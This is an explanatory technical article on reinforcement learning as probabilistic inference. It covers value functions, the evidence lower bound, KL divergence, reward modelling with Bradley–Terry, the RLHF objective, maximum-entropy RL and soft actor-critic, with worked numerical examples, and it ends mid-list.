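# Variational and probabilistic inference in reinforcement learning, and its use in reward modelling and inferring objectives

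## What do reinforcement learning and variational inference each compute?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for actions that earn reward. Probabilistic inference works out what is likely, given evidence. Since about 2008, researchers have shown that choosing good actions can be treated as inferring which actions are good, although the two are conventionally considered different kinds of problem because one ends in a decision and the other in a belief. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) collects the versions of this result, including Kalman duality, KL-divergence control and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

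The correspondence now matters more in practice because developers fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, using a reward function that a second model has learned from human judgements. Probability theory is relevant to how that second model learns, what fine-tuning does to the language model, and whether anyone can infer a trained system's objective from its behaviour. These questions draw on both reinforcement learning and variational inference, which share almost no vocabulary.

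### Rewards, policies and values

Reinforcement learning is usually formulated as a Markov decision process. An agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function gives the reward for each action in each state. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

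*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses a world small enough to solve by hand, a column of five cells. The top and bottom cells end the episode. In the three cells between them (A, B and C, from the top down), the agent can move up or down. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1 and every other move earns 0, so the best policy is to go down.

What the agent should maximise is the expected return. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

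$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away, so a discounting agent prefers shorter routes. γ can also be seen as a survival probability, where the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ.

Two functions summarise how good a situation is. The state value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π only afterwards. An asterisk marks the values under the best possible policy. With γ = 0.9, Murphy's column has these values:

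| Cell | V, moving at random | V*, best policy | Q* of moving up | Q* of moving down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.170 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.378 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.670 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

The same cell has a different value under a different policy, because its value depends on what the agent is expected to do next. The value also depends on the discount. At γ = 0, every entry for Q* is zero except the last move down from C. At γ = 1, both moves from B have a value of exactly 1, since the agent can move up and still come back, so the values can't be used to choose between them.

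Nobody needs to add up infinitely many rewards to get these numbers. The return satisfies a recursion (the right-hand side of the formula above), and taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation. For the best policy it reads:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

In cell B, moving down earns no immediate reward and leads to C, where the best move is worth 1, so Q* is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving up leads to A, where the best move is worth 0.81, so Q* is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The value iteration algorithm starts with a guess of zero everywhere and applies the equation repeatedly. The first sweep gives C its value of 1, the second gives B 0.9, and the third gives A 0.81, after which the values stop changing. Murphy shows that every sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, and that the optimal values are the equation's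 only solution. Almost all reinforcement learning algorithms estimate value functions, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), and most of them use this recursion in some form.

A table of values stops being practical once the states number in the billions, and the agent seldom knows the transition probabilities anyway. Learning algorithms therefore approximate V, Q or the policy with neural networks and fit them to sampled experience. What they sample are trajectories, sequences of states and actions, and a policy gives each trajectory τ a probability:

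$$p(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The agent controls only the π factors. Levine connects reinforcement learning to inference by adding to this distribution a variable that marks each step as optimal or not.

Murphy notes that every finite Markov decision process has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so the classical reinforcement learning problem is to find a single best action in each state. Inference instead produces a whole distribution, and this difference is an obstacle to connecting the two.

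### Bayes' rule and its denominator

Let z stand for what is unknown (a hypothesis, or a set of hidden quantities) and x for the data. The prior p(z) holds the probabilities before the data arrive, and the likelihood p(x | z) is the probability of the data if z is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over the unknowns once the evidence has come in:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\, p(z)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_z p(x \mid z)\, p(z)$$

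Suppose two hypotheses each have a prior of 0.5, and the data have probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The numerators in Bayes' rule are then 0.4 and 0.1. Their sum, 0.5, is the denominator p(x), usually called the evidence, and dividing by it gives a posterior of (0.8, 0.2).

With two hypotheses the sum has two terms, but realistic models have far more. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of sorting n data points into K clusters whose centres are also unknown. The evidence is then a sum over all $K^n$ possible assignments of points to clusters. With three clusters and a hundred points, that is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ terms. Each term is easy to compute, but there are too many for any computer to add up. In other models the evidence is an integral with no closed form.

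For decades, the usual way around this problem was Markov chain Monte Carlo. The method takes a random walk through the possible values of z, with rules chosen so that in the long run the walk visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability. A typical rule proposes a move and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the proposed value's posterior probability to the current value's. The evidence cancels in this ratio, so the method doesn't need to compute it. The visited values serve as samples from the posterior.

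Variational inference replaces the Markov chain's walk with an optimisation. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member q closest to the posterior. According to Blei and colleagues, Markov chain Monte Carlo guarantees exact samples in the limit of a long run but needs more computation, while variational inference tends to be faster but only finds an approximation to the target. They would use Markov chain Monte Carlo on a small data set that took twenty years to collect, and variational inference on a billion text documents. They also concede that statisticians understand variational inference less well, and its relative accuracy was still an open question when they wrote.

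### The evidence lower bound

"Closest" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Minimising it against the posterior looks hopeless at first, because the posterior contains the evidence that nobody can compute. Writing the posterior as p(z, x)/p(x) separates the difficulty out:

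$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(z \mid x)) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z,x)] + \log p(x)$$

The last term does not depend on q. The other two involve only q and the joint probability p(z, x), which is just prior times likelihood. Flip their signs and they form the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z,x)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)] = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(z \mid x))$$

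The KL divergence cannot be negative, so the ELBO cannot exceed the log evidence, log p(x). Raising the ELBO shrinks the divergence by the same amount and does not require knowing log p(x).

The two hypotheses from before provide a simple check. Using natural logarithms, the log evidence is log 0.5 = −0.693. For the approximation q = (0.5, 0.5), the ELBO is 0.5 log 0.4 + 0.5 log 0.1 − log 0.5 = −0.916, which is 0.223 below the log evidence. Computing the KL divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to the true posterior (0.8, 0.2) directly also gives 0.223. A better approximation, q = (0.7, 0.3), raises the ELBO to −0.721 and reduces the gap to 0.028. The gap is zero when q equals the true posterior.

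Splitting the joint probability into its two factors gives another form of the same quantity:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(z))$$

The first term favours hypotheses that explain the data, and the second penalises q for moving away from the prior. Language model training also uses an objective of this form, an expected score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

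People often use the ELBO to choose between models because it approximates the log evidence. Blei and colleagues report that this sometimes works in practice but has no justification in theory, since the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence may be wider for one model than for another.

### Why the direction of the KL divergence matters

Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. The divergence from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.193, whereas the other direction gave 0.223. The difference is small here, but it matters when the target has several peaks and the approximating family is too simple to match them.

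In this example, the target distribution p puts probability 0.495 on the left, 0.01 in the middle and 0.495 on the right. The only two candidates are a flat distribution with a third on each position, and a narrow one with 0.98 on the left and 0.01 on each of the others.

| Candidate q | KL(p ‖ q) | KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.356 | 0.905 |
| Narrow | 1.593 | 0.630 |

Under the "forward" direction, KL(p ‖ q), the flat candidate scores much better. The average is taken over places where the target p has its mass, so the narrow candidate is heavily penalised for putting almost no mass on the right-hand peak. Under the "reverse" direction, KL(q ‖ p), the narrow candidate scores better because the average is taken over places where q has its mass. The flat candidate is penalised for putting a third of its mass on the empty middle, while the narrow one is penalised little for missing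 a peak where it has almost no mass. The same happens when a single bell curve is fitted to a smooth two-peaked target. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) shows the forward fit stretching over both peaks and the reverse fit concentrating on one of them.

Variational inference uses the reverse direction of the KL divergence, mostly for convenience. Its averages are over q, which is easy to sample, whereas the forward direction requires averages over the intractable posterior. Blei and colleagues note that variational inference generally underestimates the variance of the posterior, and they attribute this overconfidence to the objective. The effect depends on the family of approximations being too small. If the family contains the posterior, both directions have their minimum there, and any missing peaks are due to the optimisation.

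### Gradients through random samples

To maximise the ELBO with a neural network, an algorithm needs its gradient with respect to the parameters of q. This gradient is hard to estimate because those parameters also determine which samples are drawn. The direct estimate multiplies each sample's score by the gradient of its log probability, but Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, reject it as too noisy to be practical. They use the reparameterisation trick instead. To sample z from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the algorithm draws ε from a fixed standard Gaussian and sets z = μ + σε. This makes z a smooth function of μ and σ, so the algorithm can differentiate through it using the chain rule.

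For example, if the score is z² and μ = σ = 1, the true gradient with respect to μ is 2. Both estimates average 2, but the direct one has a variance of 30 and the reparameterised one has a variance of 4. According to *A practical tutorial on Variational Bayes* (2021), as few as 5 samples per step can suffice with the trick in typical applications, while the direct estimate needs hundreds or more, even with a standard correction for noise. Kingma and Welling found one sample per data point sufficient with batches of 100. The trick requires a continuous z and a differentiable score. A language model's choice of word is discrete and cannot vary smoothly from one word to another, which is one reason why policy-gradient methods for language models still use the noisier estimate.

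### Treating choices as evidence

Inferring what someone wants from what they do requires a model of how wants produce actions. Perfect optimality is a poor candidate, because a single mistake would then have probability zero under the true reward function and rule it out for good. Boltzmann rationality is the usual softer assumption. It makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

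$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\alpha\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The rationality coefficient α sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. In cell B of the column, where down is worth 0.9 and up 0.729, an agent with α = 0 goes down half the time, one with α = 1 does so 54% of the time, and one with α = 10 does so 85% of the time. For any α above 0, the agent picks the worse option less often when the difference in value is larger. Murphy gives the same formula as a rule for how a learning agent tries out actions, with a temperature equal to 1/α. Using the formula to describe people is a convenient assumption.

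The Bradley–Terry model covers the case where a person compares two items. Each item i has a score $r_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j depends on i's lead, $d = r_i - r_j$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(d), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and α = 1, after dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of i's score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. To learn the scores, one maximises the probability of the recorded judgements, which for each pair means minimising −log σ(score of the preferred item − score of the rejected one). This loss is 0.31 when the model scores the preferred item one point higher and 1.31 when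 it scores it one point lower. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, and the form's record does not support a much stronger claim.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure that brings these pieces together in language models. Lambert takes as the standard version the recipe behind InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI published in 2022. In the first stage, developers train a raw language model on roughly 10,000 example answers, so that it responds to requests where it would otherwise just continue the text. In the second, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt (33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case) and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. This is a language model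 with its output layer changed to produce a single score. The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper, on 31,000 prompts, where the policy π generates replies y to prompts x and training adjusts it to maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, the language model from which this stage starts, and the KL coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to it. Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference model will produce poor replies that still get high scores. The objective can be given a Bayesian reading because it resembles the second form of the ELBO.

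This is a very simple Markov decision process. The state is the prompt, the action is usually the whole reply, and the episode ends after one step without discounting, so Q equals the reward and the Bellman equation has no future value to add. Conversations over several turns and agents that use tools have longer horizons.

Training recipes have grown much longer since 2022. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Several developers, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, have recently trained separate specialist models and then distilled them into one.

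## How can choosing actions be written as probabilistic inference?

A policy gives every trajectory a probability, but that distribution has no term for reward. Levine adds reward by defining an event that is more probable when rewards are high. If we assume that the event happened, Bayes' rule gives the actions that probably led to it. In a deterministic environment, this produces a sensible policy directly. If outcomes are partly random, the same calculation produces a risk-seeking policy, and correcting this requires variational inference.

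### The optimality variable

At each step t, Levine adds a binary "optimality variable" $O_t$, where 1 means that the step is optimal. Its probability depends on the reward:

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t))$$

A reward of 0 gives a probability of 1, a reward of −2 gives 0.135, and a reward of −10 gives about 0.00005. A positive reward would give a probability above 1, so the definition requires rewards of at most zero. Levine considers this a weak requirement, since one can subtract the largest possible reward from every reward. Over a fixed number of steps, this lowers every trajectory's total by the same amount. The subtraction needs more care when the agent can end an episode early, because it is then applied more times in longer episodes.

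Now suppose that $O_t = 1$ at every step from 1 to T. Before this evidence arrives, the model treats all actions as equally likely. (Levine notes that any other prior over actions could go into the reward instead.) Multiplying the probabilities together gives the posterior over trajectories:

$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \propto \Big[p(s_1) \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big] \exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

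The bracket is the probability that the environment produces these states in response to these actions, and the exponential depends on the total reward. In a deterministic environment with a known starting state, the bracket is the same for every possible trajectory, so their relative probabilities depend only on total reward. A trajectory that earns one point less than another is about 2.7 times less probable, and one that earns three points less is about 20 times less probable.

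In Murphy's column of cells, an agent now starts in cell B and makes exactly two moves. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes entering the bottom cell worth 0 and any other move worth −1. Going down twice then earns a total of −1, and each of the other three sequences earns −2. Each sequence had a prior probability of 0.25. Conditioning on optimality raises the probability of going down twice to 0.475 and lowers the others to 0.175 each. The agent therefore moves down first with probability 0.475 + 0.175 = 0.65.

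### Backward messages and soft values

Listing every trajectory quickly becomes impossible, since ten actions and twenty steps already allow 10²⁰ action sequences. Levine instead uses a standard inference algorithm for chains of variables, which starts at the last step and passes a summary of the later evidence back to each earlier step. These summaries are called backward messages. The message $\beta_t(s,a)$ is the probability that every step from t onwards is optimal, given that the agent takes action a in state s. The message $\beta_t(s)$ averages this over the |A| available actions:

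$$\beta_t(s,a) = \exp(r(s,a)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \beta_{t+1}(s'), \qquad \beta_t(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \beta_t(s,a)$$

Bayes' rule turns the messages into a policy. Whether the earlier steps were optimal has no bearing on the current action once the state is known, so the policy needs only the messages from the future:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = p(a \mid s, O_{t:T} = 1) = \frac{\beta_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \beta_t(s,a')}$$

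In the column, with one move left, the messages in C are 1 for down and 0.368 for up, which average 0.684. In A, both messages are 0.368, so their average is also 0.368. One step earlier, in B, the messages are 0.368 × 0.684 = 0.252 for down and 0.368 × 0.368 = 0.135 for up. Dividing 0.252 by their sum gives 0.65 again, without listing any trajectories.

The link to reinforcement learning appears when one takes logarithms. Let Q(s,a) be the logarithm of β(s,a) and V(s) the logarithm of β(s), leaving out constants that depend only on the number of actions and steps. In a deterministic environment, where action a leads to state s′, the recursion becomes:

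$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$$

This is the Bellman equation, except that it replaces the largest Q with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, known as a soft maximum, which is why Levine calls Q and V soft value functions. The policy is the Boltzmann formula with a rationality coefficient of 1.

The soft maximum approaches the ordinary maximum as rewards are scaled up. With two actions worth −1 and −2, the soft maximum is −0.69 and the agent picks the better action 73% of the time. If the rewards are ten times larger, at −10 and −20, the soft maximum is −9.99995 and the agent picks the better action 99.995% of the time. In a deterministic environment, the model therefore approaches classical reinforcement learning, in which the agent always picks the best action, as rewards are scaled up.

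### What goes wrong when outcomes are random

When an action can lead to several states, the logarithm of the message recursion is:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V(s')\big]$$

This equation averages the exponentials of the next states' values, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation averages the values themselves. A single very good outcome can therefore dominate the result, however bad the others are. Levine calls the resulting Q-functions optimistic and the behaviour risk-seeking.

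For example, suppose an agent has one choice to make. A safe action leads to a reward of −2. A risky action leads to 0 with probability 0.2 and to −10 with probability 0.8, so its expected reward is −8. Exact inference values the risky action at:

$$\log(0.2 \times e^{0} + 0.8 \times e^{-10}) = \log 0.20004 = -1.61$$

That is better than −2, so the policy picks the risky action about 60% of the time. The policy's expected reward is −5.6, which is worse than the −5 expected from choosing by coin toss.

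Larger rewards make this worse, although they brought the deterministic model closer to classical reinforcement learning. With rewards ten times larger, the agent picks the risky action more than 99.99% of the time. Smaller rewards help only up to a point, because they also push the policy towards choosing at random. In this example, the agent picks the risky action at least 30% of the time however the rewards are rescaled.

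This happens because the analyst has conditioned on success, which is evidence about luck as well as about actions. If the agent took the risky action and the step turned out to be optimal, the posterior probability that the good outcome occurred is 0.2/0.20004, or 99.98%, although its real probability is still 20%. This is correct reasoning about the past, like inferring that a gambler who came home rich had a lucky night. But it's a bad way to choose an action, because the agent can't control its luck.

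*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) splits the variational objective into parts that show how large the error is. If the approximating distribution has its own version of the dynamics, the objective is expected reward minus two penalties, one for assuming dynamics that differ from the real ones and one for departing from the prior over actions. In the example, assuming near-certain luck adds a penalty of about 1.61 but avoids an expected loss of 8, so the optimal distribution assumes the luck. Levine similarly describes the mistake as letting the agent influence the dynamics, subject to a penalty.

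*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the optimism as an artefact of exact inference. Tolpin (2026), however, points out in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* that exact inference maximises the logarithm of the expected exponentiated return, a standard objective in risk-sensitive control. Someone who wants a risk-seeking agent could choose this objective deliberately. Here it is a problem because it is a side effect of a derivation meant to maximise expected reward.

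How much this distorts the agent's choices depends on how widely the outcomes vary. Tolpin gives formulas for a choice between two actions that each earn a reward of 1 or 0. If their chances of earning 1 are 90% and 10%, exact inference picks the better action 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the repaired version below. That difference would hardly be noticeable, but rewards ranging from 0 to −10 reverse the agent's preference.

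### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair is to approximate the trajectory posterior with a distribution q that isn't allowed to alter the environment. It uses the real starting distribution and the real transition probabilities, and only the policy is free:

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The evidence is now that every step was optimal, and the unknown is the trajectory. In the ELBO, the joint probability and q contain the same starting and transition probabilities, which cancel. What remains, apart from a constant for the uniform prior over actions, is:

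$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_q\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big]$$

The term $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Maximising the ELBO therefore maximises expected reward plus policy entropy, which is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

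The best policy again comes from working backwards. At the last step, the terms to maximise can be rewritten as:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)] = V(s) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \exp(r(s,\cdot) - V(s))\big)$$

where V(s) is the soft maximum of the rewards. The best policy is therefore exp(r − V), which removes the KL term, and the value it achieves is V. One step earlier, the agent receives its immediate reward and entropy plus the average of V over the states that might follow. Repeating the argument gives the soft Bellman backup:

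$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

The maximum over actions is still soft, but the average over outcomes is now an ordinary average. In the example, the risky action is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−10) = −8 and the safe one is still worth −2. The agent picks the risky action about 0.25% of the time and has an expected reward of −2.01.

| | Value of risky action | Chance of picking it | Expected reward |
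|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | −1.61 | 60% | −5.58 |
| Dynamics held fixed | −8 | 0.25% | −2.01 |

The approximation here is deliberately poor, although in ordinary variational inference a richer family of distributions would be an improvement. In this example, the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence is 0.905 at the best policy. It cannot close, because the exact posterior makes lucky transitions more likely than they really are, while q must keep the true transition probabilities. Levine admits that the fix is "a bit unsatisfying" as a departure from the usual graphical-model framework, though he shows that it is a standard form of structured variational inference. The reason for the restriction is that an agent controls only its actions, and one could reasonably object that this reason comes from outside the theory of inference.

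### What the entropy term changes

The repaired objective still differs from the classical reinforcement learning objective. Multiplying every reward by α before exponentiating is equivalent to weighting the entropy by 1/α, so the agent approaches the classical solution as α grows. This limit also holds in random environments when the dynamics are fixed. At any finite α, the agent gives up some expected reward to make its actions less predictable.

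The trade-off between reward and entropy also affects which states the agent visits. Levine distinguishes the maximum-entropy objective from entropy regularisation, a common technique that adds the gradient of the policy's entropy at the states the agent visits. Regularisation discourages the policy from becoming deterministic too soon. The maximum-entropy objective also counts future entropy as part of a state's value, so the agent will seek out states where it can act unpredictably without losing much reward.

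Tolpin gives an example where this has an odd consequence. One action ends the episode with a reward of 1. The other earns nothing and either ends the episode or returns the agent to the same choice, with a 50% chance of each. If the second action always ended the episode, the maximum-entropy agent would take the reward 73% of the time. When the agent can return, it takes the reward only 55% of the time. Returning adds no reward, but it gives the agent another choice to randomise, which increases the objective.

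Tolpin's own proposal avoids this by inferring a deterministic policy instead of a trajectory. It gives each policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return. Because it averages over luck before exponentiating, it isn't risk-seeking, and it has no entropy term. The probability of taking the reward stays at 73% however likely the return is. For any single-step choice, including the one between the safe and risky actions above, his method agrees with Levine's repair.

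The inference algorithm can reintroduce the effect of luck. Tolpin approximates his posterior by simulating several candidate policies at once and giving more weight to those with better results. He tested this on a small slippery grid where the shortest route to a goal passes a swamp, and moves go as intended only half the time. When each candidate had its own random slips, a candidate could score well because it was lucky, and the inferred policy frequently took the short route beside the swamp. When all the candidates faced the same slips, the inferred policy mostly took the safer move away from the swamp.

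### Planning as a separate kind of inference

Researchers also disagree about which inference problem planning corresponds to. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares the candidates. Marginal inference sums over all actions and outcomes, as the backward messages do. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable combination of actions and outcomes. Marginal MAP sums over outcomes and then finds the best sequence of actions. The paper shows that each maximises the same expected log probability plus a different entropy term, and that planning needs its own entropy term, which leaves out the entropy of the actions.

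Marginal MAP commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance, whereas a policy can react to what happens. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested this difference with a task in which the agent could give up some reward to control how much it would need to react. Their planning algorithm kept the need to react at its maximum and earned a reward of 1. A strong existing planner based on marginal MAP gave up reward to make the world more predictable, and earned 0.33.

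They also generated 5,000 small random decision problems and compared the methods at different levels of randomness. Their approximate algorithm beat every other kind of inference when randomness was high, but exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better when it was low. This fits their theoretical result that both coincide with planning in deterministic environments. They also compared their algorithm with the marginal MAP planner on six sets of competition tasks, four of which were nearly deterministic. Its advantage was clearest on the two sets with substantial randomness.

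Their formula maximises $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda \sum_t r_t)]$ over policies, where λ sets the attitude to risk. It gives ordinary expected reward only as λ approaches zero, so using the formula does not by itself remove risk-seeking. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the best policy under this formula takes the risk at λ = 1 and switches to the safe action once λ falls below about 0.8. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also observe that Levine corrects the maximum-entropy problem for random environments but does not correct standard planning.

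*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 2024 formulation is equivalent to ordinary variational inference with an added entropy correction.

### Earlier versions

Levine's tutorial brings together ideas that others had reached in different ways. He traces the connection between control and inference to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1960 described how an algorithm for estimating the hidden state of a linear system could also control one with quadratic costs. In this linear-quadratic case, the average action of the maximum-entropy policy is the best deterministic action, but this isn't true in general.

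From 2006 onwards, Emanuel Todorov developed a class of problems that are unusually easy to solve. The agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state, rather than picking from a list of actions, and is penalised for moving them away from what they would be if it did nothing. The Bellman equation for these problems becomes linear once the values are exponentiated, and Todorov later recognised the calculation as backward message passing. Hilbert Kappen had found a similar result in 2005 for continuous systems with Gaussian noise, where the optimal cost can be written as an integral over possible paths.

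Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, brought the two together by writing the entire cost of control as a KL divergence. If q is the distribution over trajectories without control and C(τ) is the cost of the states visited, the agent chooses a distribution p to minimise:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \mathbb{E}_p[C(\tau)], \qquad \text{with solution} \quad p(\tau) \propto q(\tau)\exp(-C(\tau))$$

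Any method for approximate inference can then be used for control. One test used a game in which hunters on a grid can catch hares alone or cooperate to catch more valuable stags. With ten hunters on 400 cells, exact calculation was infeasible, but an approximate message-passing algorithm found coordinated plans. When the penalty for departing from a random walk dominated, every hunter went after a hare. When the penalty's relative weight was a hundred times smaller, the hunters cooperated to catch stags, except for a few who were too far away.

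Exact inference gives the right answer in this class of problems because the agent can change the transition probabilities by accepting a penalty. In the earlier example, it could accept a penalty of 1.61 and get the good outcome. Applying the same calculation to an agent that can only choose actions produces the risk-seeking flaw. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that many control problems fall outside their class.

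Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey took another approach in 2006, treating the policy as a set of unknown parameters in the model. Their algorithm alternates between inferring what happens under the current policy and improving that policy. Levine notes that it does maximise expected reward. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that it handles more general rewards than their own method, but it needs repeated passes where theirs needs one. In 2009 Toussaint adapted expectation propagation, an approximate message-passing method, to planning. *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (2022) places Toussaint's 2009 paper with Levine's and Kappen's in a "backward" tradition of reasoning from outcomes to their causes. A separate "forward" tradition goes back to Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in 1997.

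Brian Ziebart started from the inverse problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. He and his colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008, and Levine takes the name "maximum-entropy reinforcement learning" from that work. They encountered the same optimism in random environments and corrected it in 2010 with a principle called maximum causal entropy. Levine shows that the resulting algorithm, which predates the derivation given here by about eight years, is identical to his variational one.

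### What the optimality variable means

Nobody observes $O_t$, since an agent deciding what to do has no evidence that its future steps will be optimal. Tolpin calls such variables fictitious observations. Levine shows that they are unnecessary, because multiplying each trajectory's probability by exp(r) at every step, as Ziebart did, gives the same policy without them. This version also doesn't require rewards to be negative.

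The word "optimal" is also misleading if taken literally. In the example, the safe action is the best one available, but its probability of being optimal is 0.135, lower than the risky action's 0.20. These probabilities have no meaning on their own, since subtracting 1 from every reward would multiply both by 0.37 and leave the policy unchanged. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant does change the policy, although in classical reinforcement learning it would not change which policy is best. The designer therefore has to decide what the scale of the rewards means in this model. Tolpin interprets it as strength of preference, so that a small difference in return means a weak preference between two policies.

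The agent in the example knows every reward and every probability, yet its policy is still random, so the posterior over actions doesn't express doubt about which action is best either. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) covers the harder case of an agent that must learn how an unknown system works, where real uncertainty would matter.

The variable $O_t$ has a more natural meaning in inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses the direction of inference by starting from the observed behaviour of a person or machine. There, setting $O_t = 1$ means assuming that the behaviour was good. This is an empirical assumption that can be wrong, for instance if the person was careless. When an agent uses the same model to choose its own actions, setting $O_t = 1$ is a way of stating the objective.

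## Which learning algorithms follow from treating control as inference?

The soft Bellman backup assumes known transition probabilities and a table of values. Two families of algorithm apply the inference view with neural networks trained on recorded transitions (a state, an action, a reward and the next state). The first family, which includes soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, estimates soft values and fits the policy directly to them. The second, which includes maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, alternates between estimating which actions were probably good and training the policy to imitate them.

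### Soft Q-learning

Soft Q-learning trains a network Q on the soft backup itself. For a recorded transition from s to s′ it computes a target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \eta \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s',a')/\eta\big)$$

The algorithm then adjusts the network to move Q(s,a) closer to the target y. The temperature η, which equals 1/α in the Boltzmann formula, sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. Suppose the reward is −1, γ is 0.9, η is 1, and the next state offers two actions worth −1 and −2. The soft target is −1.62. Ordinary Q-learning would give −1.9 because it uses only the better action. The soft target is higher because it includes the value of being able to act randomly in the next state.

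With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral, and there is no simple way to draw an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/η). According to *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), the 2017 version of soft Q-learning trained a second network to produce approximate samples, and its convergence depended on how good those samples were.

### Soft actor-critic

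Soft actor-critic (SAC) avoids the integral by estimating the soft values of the agent's current policy instead of the best one. The value network is the "critic" and the policy network is the "actor". Haarnoja and colleagues give a loop that runs as follows:

1. The agent samples an action from its policy and stores the transition in a replay buffer, a store of past experience.
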